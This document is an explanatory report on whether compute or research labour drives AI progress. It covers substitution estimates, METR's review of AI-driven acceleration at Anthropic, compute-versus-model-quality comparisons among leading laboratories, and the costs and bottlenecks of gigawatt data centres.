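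The result of such a test is easy to pass on. Once Moonshot and Z.ai had reported using Muon in large models, every other laboratory knew it was worth trying. To keep the benefit of its experiments, a compute-rich laboratory has to keep the results secret, including the failures. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds no clear acceleration in public records of algorithmic efficiency, including the speedrun, but says it is quite plausible that laboratories are making more discoveries than they disclose. Anthropic has also limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model will help with frontier model development, such as building pre-training systems.

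## Whether more research labour can replace compute

A laboratory that has too little compute to run many experiments might compensate with research labour. More or better researchers could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small runs, so they might need fewer large ones. This option is becoming more important because AI systems may soon supply far more research labour than any company could hire. How much the extra labour would help depends on how easily it can replace compute, and the main estimate from AI companies' own data produces two opposite results.

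### How economists describe substitution

Economists use a production function, F(K, L), for the research output that a laboratory gets from compute K and labour L. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), written σ:

F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above one, research labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

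With equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L). One unit of each input gives an output of 1. If labour grows tenfold while compute stays at 1, output rises only to 1.8, and even unlimited labour cannot raise it above 2. With that much labour, researchers have far more ideas than the chips can test. The next table shows output for other values of σ, with the same weights and one unit of compute.

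| σ | 10 units of labour | 100 units of labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

A σ below one therefore does not determine how soon compute will limit research. At a σ of 0.8, output still has a ceiling, but a laboratory could increase its output many times over before getting near it.

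When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas function. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses this form in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with output proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45. Ten times the labour then gives about 3.5 times the output, and ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times. The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, so ten times the labour could give anywhere from two to five times the output. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

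### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the way companies divide their research budgets. A company that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will shift toward whichever input becomes cheaper, and it will shift further if one input can easily do the other's work. In the CES model this gives

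ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, the company doubles its compute per employee and the split of its budget stays the same. If σ is 0.5, compute per employee rises only 1.4-fold, so a growing share of the budget goes to staff.

Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use about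 six times as much of it per employee, so labour and compute look highly substitutable.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which assumes that a laboratory needs experiments close in size to the models it plans to release. Instead of raw compute, the production function contains the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

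The factor x reflects how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size run, x is 1,000. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

Counting experiments reverses the answer because an experiment became more expensive while a FLOP became cheaper. For example, if the price of a FLOP falls tenfold, final training runs grow a hundredfold and wages stay the same, an experiment that uses 1 per cent of the final run's compute costs ten times as much as before. If we count FLOP, the company is spending a larger share of its budget on something that has become cheaper, as buyers do when it can replace other things they pay for. If we count experiments, it is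 spending a larger share on something that has become more expensive, which it would do only if staff were a poor replacement for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not settle which version is right. The data on raw compute are better, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct measure. Both versions use data from only four companies. Most of the quantities in the data also rose together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of prices from the general growth of the industry.

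### The assumed ratio of research to training compute

The data on research compute are the weakest, because companies rarely disclose it. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The ratio is probably too low. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year, so much of what OpenAI called training compute must have gone to other work.

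A constant error of this kind does not change the slope, σ. If true research compute is always q times the estimate, ln q becomes part of the constant in the equation. Even if q differs between companies, σ stays the same, because the regression gives each company its own constant.

An error that drifts over time changes the slope. If the true ratio of research to training compute doubled for every tenfold rise in wages relative to the price of compute, σ in the raw-compute version would be about 2.88 instead of 2.58. The ratio would have to fall about 38-fold for each such rise to bring σ down to one. Drift on that scale seems unlikely, so this assumption probably did not produce the finding that raw compute and labour are substitutes.

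The near-frontier version is much less reliable. By assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute, Whitfill and Wu in effect assume that E, each company's number of experiments, stayed the same for ten years. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. Because the regression holds training compute fixed, it also holds the assumed research compute fixed, so only headcount can vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount changed little with relative prices, which is weak evidence that researchers need large experiments.

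### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

Labour can replace compute much more easily if laboratories do not need larger experiments as their models grow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find mixed evidence on whether they do. Small runs may reveal little about what works at much larger scales, as with OpenAI's 2020 rule for model size. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and further research could plausibly improve those extrapolations.

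In the near-frontier version of the model, better extrapolation means a larger x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which is reasonable as long as AI systems are no better than people at learning from small experiments. If AI raised x tenfold, a laboratory could learn as much from a tenth of the research compute. Labour would then have replaced compute, even though labour and experiments are complements in the formula.

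AI systems have begun to show this kind of judgement. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. If better choices let a laboratory learn as much from half the experiment compute, this has the same effect in Greenblatt's formula as doubling that compute, which would raise research output by about 37 per cent. However, AI systems may judge less well when a method's benefit appears only in very large training runs, where experiments need the most compute.

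### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI research labour comes from inside Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR had scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

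METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. From this and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

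METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told the evaluators that, before AI, some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of coding, but that staff now tested far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

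Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, because it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR that a shortage of experiment compute is not one.

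### How much more productive the researchers became

If AI labour alone doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) puts the present speed-up at perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on both methods and training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Cotra's estimate is higher because faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speed-up in their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

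An estimate based on code is much lower. Kwa (2026), who also works at METR but was giving only his own opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI did not speed up the rest of their work. With a Cobb-Douglas function, output per researcher then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Setting the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work anywhere from 0.5 to 2 barely changes this result. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers would have had no reason to produce close to eight times as much code.

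Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5-fold, partly because AI may write longer code than people do, or code that adds little to research. He thinks an uplift below twofold is unlikely but possible. By Greenblatt's exponents, a 2.8-fold uplift would make research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold uplift. Kwa wrote in July, so his figure may be out of date. But if AI had made Anthropic's researchers only two or three times as productive, something else must have contributed to a doubling of overall progress.

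### Growth in R&D compute as a rival explanation

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the missing factor is the compute researchers use to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in R&D compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more R&D compute.

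If labour and R&D compute both rise by a factor of m, Greenblatt's formula implies that research output rises by a factor of m^0.55 × m^0.45 = m. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the increase and compute for 45 per cent. If the same split applies to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR credited to AI, AI labour accounts for only 44 per cent of the total acceleration and R&D compute for 36 per cent.

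The argument is based on what a rational laboratory would do, so it holds only if Anthropic actually increased its R&D compute in step with AI's help. Anthropic's total compute spending grew quickly in 2026, but its R&D compute was already growing before then, and only growth above the earlier rate can explain an acceleration. Even ordinary growth raises research output. On Kwa's figures, tripling compute every year raises it by about 1.6× a year under Greenblatt's formula, without any help from AI labour.

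Extra chips may also become more expensive as a company buys more of them or diverts them from serving customers. In that case Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI labour would account for more of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports Tadepalli's calculation that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling before AI's share reached 80 per cent.

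Part of the disagreement may be over whether to credit AI or compute for the same results. If AI's help made the extra compute worth buying, METR could reasonably credit AI. But the distinction matters to a laboratory that cannot get the extra compute. If AI triples its researchers' productivity but its R&D compute stays on the old path, its research speeds up about 1.8-fold, compared with threefold for a rival that also triples its compute.

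### The limits of working in parallel

AI can add labour by making each researcher faster or by running many copies of a model at once. Greenblatt uses the term "serial labour acceleration" for everyone in a company doing all their work several times as fast, and his exponent of 0.55 applies to this kind of added labour. He considers hiring several times as many people much less useful. A large group tends to duplicate work, and its members often have to wait for one another's results. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

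Whitfill and Wu allow for diminishing returns by raising total research effort to a power λ, which is at most one. If λ were 0.5, ten times the effort would produce only about 3.2 times the progress. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more, and adding researchers does little to shorten a run that has already started.

Many copies of a weak researcher may not replace one good one either. Standard models of innovation imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible in his October paper on the intelligence explosion. His model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Running more copies, or more efficient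 ones, helps only until the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

These limits would reduce a compute-rich laboratory's advantage in AI labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute could still run hundreds of thousands, while leading companies now employ thousands of people. If most of the additional copies repeated one another's work, the larger laboratory might not discover much more than the smaller one.

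### What substitution would mean for a lead

The value of σ affects how much a compute advantage is worth, but the direction of the effect depends on how scarce labour is. In the following table, the leader has ten units of compute, the follower has one, and both inputs have equal weight. Each figure is the leader's research output as a multiple of the follower's.

| Labour available | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
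|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit at each laboratory | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 units at each laboratory | 9.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 units at the leader, 1 at the follower | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Complementarity between labour and compute helps the follower when labour is scarce at both laboratories, because the leader doesn't have enough researchers to make full use of its chips. It helps the leader when labour is plentiful at both, because each laboratory then has more ideas than it can test, and the leader, with ten times the compute, can test about ten times as many. The leader's advantage nearly disappears only when labour is plentiful and can easily replace compute.

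A laboratory with few chips is unlikely to be in that position, because AI researchers also run on compute. In the last row of the table, each laboratory's supply of AI labour is proportional to its compute, so the leader can run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments. Multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies the output of a CES function by ten, whatever the value of σ. Easy substitution lets the follower divide its chips more freely between researchers and experiments, but the follower still has only a tenth as many chips as the leader. Renting a model from another company does not avoid the problem, because the price has to cover the chips that run it.

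A follower with excellent staff can still make up for part of a shortage of compute, because human labour does not itself require chips. METR found that AI could not yet make major advances in the most important parts of training a model without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimated in September that each one-point gain in AI capability on the ECI was raising research productivity by about 9 per cent, less than the 15 per cent needed for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. As AI takes over more of the research, good staff will make up for less of a shortage of chips.

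Ten times the research effort would give the leader less than ten times the progress, because parallel work has diminishing returns and each new idea is harder to find than the last. The leader's discoveries extend its lead only while rivals cannot use them. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence suggests the company thinks other laboratories could move faster if they knew what it had learned.

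## Whether the developers with the most compute have the best models

Developers with ten times as much compute as a rival usually have better models. Among the five American developers with the most compute, however, those with more compute have not reliably had better models. The evidence comes from a statistical study of models released up to early 2025 and from comparisons of whole laboratories in 2026.

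### How much of a model's score compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested whether leading developers owe their results to training compute or to private methods, the "secret sauce" of the title. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They calculated training compute as c = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text, and fitted this equation:

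ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of a right answer. The term δ has one value for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress that developers share. The term ν has one value for each major developer, and ε is the residual for each model.

The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. Dividing any other effect by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. For example, models from the last of three periods had log-odds 0.69 higher than comparable models from the first, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024.

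The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent. The best of the last period, GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent with about 5,000 times the compute, by the paper's figures. This is a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's methods 0.3. The terms specific to each model subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 did by Meta's. The paper's headline finding, that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance, is based on these same two models, with shares of 77 per cent for Llama 2 and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

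Compute matters less across the whole sample. It explains 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and 47 per cent remains unexplained after accounting for compute, period and developer. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 61 times as much from their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

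Private methods made the most difference for small models. The least compute a major developer used to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and shared and private methods contributed about equally. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then distilling it, and the formula for c leaves out the larger model's training. Some of the apparent effect of private methods in small models is therefore due to compute that the developer spent on other models.

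### Doubts about the compute figures

The 809 models amount to fewer than 809 independent observations, because most come from a public leaderboard where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues gave each derived model its base model's token count unless its developer had published another.

The study also provides little evidence about the private methods of the laboratories that matter most here. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but none of these results is statistically significant. A rough 95 per cent interval for OpenAI runs from one-fifth to more than 500 times the efficiency of small developers.

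For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to use compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. Its figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is almost certainly too high. The largest and longest run that Epoch AI considered in its cost estimate would use only 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even if every chip ran constantly at its 8-bit peak rate. At a more realistic 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak rate, Epoch's range gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With these lower figures and the study's coefficients, compute would still account for roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, so the study's main result holds.

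A second correction weakens the result more. To check their result, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI figures, which left DeepSeek's V3 as the best late model. They entered V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate. They probably counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters, since doing so in the formula for training compute gives their figure. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token. With Epoch AI's estimate, growth in compute explains only about a quarter of V3's gain over Llama 2. The same error makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. Once corrected, the check no longer supports the finding about the very best models, though it doesn't refute it either, because V3 was well behind GPT-4.5.

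The percentages also depend on the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce the 77 and 88 per cent if the starting point is a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shares would be 62 and 84 per cent if it were a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP.

The study describes an older kind of model. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. When those models were included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. On a second benchmark, the hardest MATH problems, compute's share at the frontier was 73 to 75 per cent, and the spread between a developer's efficient and inefficient models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. Developers who concentrate on one skill can apparently get much further without more compute.

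### Five laboratories by compute and by model

A comparison of whole laboratories can include reasoning models and doesn't require a compute estimate for each model. The next table combines Epoch AI's estimates of compute at the end of 2025 with two measures of model quality in 2026. The first is the ECI score that Epoch AI lists for each laboratory's leading model from the first half of the year. The second is the ranking of laboratories that Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, published in early September. SpaceXAI is the new name for Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX bought.

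| Laboratory | Compute, million H100e | 90% interval | ECI score and model | Place in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 155.1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7th |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 161.0 (Claude Fable 5) | 1st |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 154.6 (Muse Spark) | 3rd |
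| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 148.9 (Grok 4.3 Beta) | 4th |

OpenAI's compute figure is better supported than Anthropic's. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, and a separate estimate based on its cloud spending nearly matches it. The figure for Anthropic starts from an estimate by OpenAI, its competitor. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts and itself at 1.9 in a memo headed "Compute is the ballgame". Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, below the 74 per cent those power figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year.

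The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how their parent companies divide their chips. Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025, probably more than any other company, but about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of the chips Google had running at 46 per cent, with a range of 32 to 67 per cent, and says this involves significant guesswork. DeepMind may therefore have less compute than some other laboratory, even if Google has the most of any company.

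The laboratories rank in almost the same order by ECI score as by compute, with only Anthropic and Google DeepMind swapped. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.9. With the September order it is 0.2, because Google DeepMind falls to last of the five and Anthropic rises to first. Neither correlation can support a statistical test. One in 24 random orders of five laboratories would match the compute order at least as well as the ECI order does, and the compute order is itself uncertain.

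The ranking of developers also changes faster than their compute does. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI in October, against 157 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September. The best models scored 169. At the usual rate of progress, 14 points a year, Google's gap fell from about ten months to less than three within about six weeks. Google's compute cannot have changed nearly as much in that time. Google had released a large new model, whereas its newest model in early September was a Flash, from its line of smaller models.

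OpenAI and Anthropic held the top two places throughout the autumn, but which came first depended on the test. In September, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra held the record in mathematics and Fable 5.1 had a three-point lead in software engineering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set an overall ECI record of 174 in November. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that covers fields such as chip design, finance and law, but judged it bad at software engineering.

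### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic reached the top with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. The gap may have been smaller for the R&D compute used to develop new models. About 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to R&D, compared with half at OpenAI, which has around a billion users to serve. If both companies divided their chips the same way as their spending, OpenAI had about 1.2 times as much R&D compute as Anthropic at the end of the year. Measured by spending over the whole year, the ratio was closer to two to one. In its memo, OpenAI mainly argued that more compute would let it serve more customers and build better products for them, which it can do without having the better model.

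Anthropic's history also suggests that good models help a developer get more compute, as well as the reverse. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e, xAI 203,000 and Meta's AI laboratory 248,000. A year later Anthropic had nearly twice as much as xAI and probably more than Meta. Its annualised revenue had reached $9 billion by then and rose to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That revenue makes it much easier to buy chips and attract investors. The near match between compute and ECI scores in the table therefore probably overstates how much of the difference in model quality is due to compute.

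Meta's experience shows that a large stock of chips is not enough to produce the best models. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models. Its largest disclosed training run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. Meta then reorganised its AI work, hired heavily and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored about three points below the best model then available, a gap of roughly three months. By September Meta had the third-best models in the ranking from Artificial Analysis. A shortage of chips does not seem to have been Meta's main problem in 2025, but having so many probably sped up its recovery once it had changed its staff.

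xAI had the opposite experience, with rapid construction and slow gains in quality. Its first data centre near Memphis, Colossus 1, had 100,000 chips running by September 2024 and twice as many by about February 2025. Grok 4, released that July, took several times as much compute to train as GPT-5, by Epoch AI's speculative estimates, but scored 147.1 on the ECI against GPT-5's 150.0. OpenAI's o3 had reached the same score as Grok 4 three months earlier. Grok 4.3 Beta, which followed in April 2026, was only 1.8 points better than Grok 4. At its average rate, the frontier would have risen about 11 points in those nine months.

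### The rental of Colossus 1

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. So Anthropic, which had less compute than its main rival, got a large data centre from another competitor without waiting for one to be built. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, and made a smaller deal with the start-up Reflection AI.

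Laboratories with better models earn more revenue per chip-hour, so they can outbid other laboratories for rented chips. A chip owner has good reason to rent to them if they can earn more from the chips than it can. A lead in models can therefore become a lead in compute, even for a company that owns few chips.

A leading laboratory could keep its rivals short of compute only if every other large owner of compute refused to supply them, including owners whose own models are not selling well. This would have been very hard to arrange at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute, and that the five laboratories together probably used less than half. The rest belonged to cloud companies and other users, many of which rent out chips.

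Renting has disadvantages, however. Google's deal works out at about $4.50 per H100e-hour, if its 110,000 chips amount to 280,000 H100e, as Epoch AI assumes. That is roughly three times the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumed for Meta's cloud contracts in late 2025. Long contracts are usually cheaper, so the two prices are not strictly comparable, but a laboratory that needs a lot of compute at short notice pays a high premium. The laboratory also depends on the owner to renew the contract. SpaceX kept most of its capacity, leaving SpaceXAI with around 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026. An owner that expected its own laboratory to gain a decisive lead would have much less reason to rent to a competitor.

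### Who can compete and who comes first

The regression and the comparison of laboratories are consistent because they cover very different ranges of compute. Mertens and colleagues compared models whose compute differed by a factor of thousands. Among the five laboratories, OpenAI had the most compute, but only 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, which had the least. Over so small a range, other differences between training runs can easily outweigh the effect of compute.

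The study's numbers allow a rough estimate of how often this would happen. If efficiency is normally distributed across a developer's models, the 41-fold spread corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.50 in log-odds for one model and 0.70 for the difference between two. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The table shows the resulting chance that the laboratory with more compute has the better model, if the two are otherwise equally good at training models. It also shows the lag that compute alone would produce if the effective compute of both grows twelvefold a year.

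| Ratio of compute | Example | Lag from compute alone | Chance that more compute wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 months | 57% |
| 2.8 | OpenAI and SpaceXAI | 5 months | 69% |
| 10 | A compute-rich and a compute-poor lab | 11 months | 87% |
| 100 | A leading lab and a small developer | 22 months | 99% |

OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic gives it only slightly better than even odds of having the better model, whereas a hundredfold advantage almost guarantees it. These odds probably understate the value of compute. A laboratory can train several candidates and release the best, which makes it less dependent on luck, and flagship models may vary less in efficiency than the mostly smaller ones in the study. But some laboratories are better at training models than others. On the ECI scores from the first half of 2026, SpaceXAI was about 11 months behind OpenAI,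 twice the lag that its compute would predict. Google DeepMind was about five months behind, although its compute implied a lag of only two weeks.

The compute needed to compete is also less fixed than these figures might suggest. In the September ranking, the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.AI both placed above Google, almost certainly with much less compute. Their position looked weaker in late October, when Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60 per cent of it relied on private test questions or withheld answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that is open or due to be, had 46. Part of the change is due to Google's model being new, but Moonshot and Z.AI may also have ranked higher in September partly because some tests used public questions.

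## Gigawatt data centres and the money behind them

A laboratory that wants to stay among the leaders needs data centres that can each draw about a gigawatt, roughly as much electricity as Seattle uses. Such a site costs around $38 billion and takes one to four years to build, which could protect a lead for a long time. But a laboratory may be able to borrow far more than it earns. Anthropic's annualised revenue was under $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, and by August 2026 lenders had committed nearly that much.

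### What a gigawatt site contains

The basic unit of an AI data centre is the rack, a cabinet just over two metres tall. One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Engineers pack the chips this tightly so data can move quickly between them. Fans cannot remove so much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large chillers outside.

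At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the first building holds about 50,000 chips and has 103 megawatts of IT power, which covers computing equipment but not cooling or other overheads. At that density, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 485,000 chips in some 6,700 racks. The site covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025. Such data centres get their electricity from the grid, on-site gas-fired plants or both, and have diesel generators for emergencies. The plans for one data centre that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of these generators.

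Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership. The research firm Bernstein attributes about 6 per cent of the cost to generators and turbines and 5 per cent to transformers, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

### What takes longest to obtain

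These cheaper items can delay the whole project, because chips bring in no revenue until they have power. The International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six bottlenecks on a timeline that runs to six years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging.

Grid connections are slow because the queue is long. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres, as Electrek reports from IEA figures. New transmission lines can take a decade, according to Quartz (2026). Some developers get power sooner by agreeing to cut their demand at peak times, for 1 to 5 per cent of the year.

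Others avoid the queue by generating their own electricity from gas, but they then have to wait for turbines. Manufacturers have sold their advanced turbines years in advance, partly because few foundries can make the heat-resistant alloys. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70 per cent in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* reports that a site running on its own gas plant also needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand.

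Permitting rules also limit the alternatives. In the United States, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces heavy permitting requirements. A gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that limit within hours, so developers keep them for emergencies.

The scarcest inputs to AI chips are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and packaging joins the stacks and the processor into one unit. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, is investing more than $50 billion a year but has warned that its capacity remains tight.

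A shortage of memory chips affects every AI laboratory at once, but power shortages vary by location. A developer that already has a large grid connection can therefore build while a richer competitor elsewhere waits for one.

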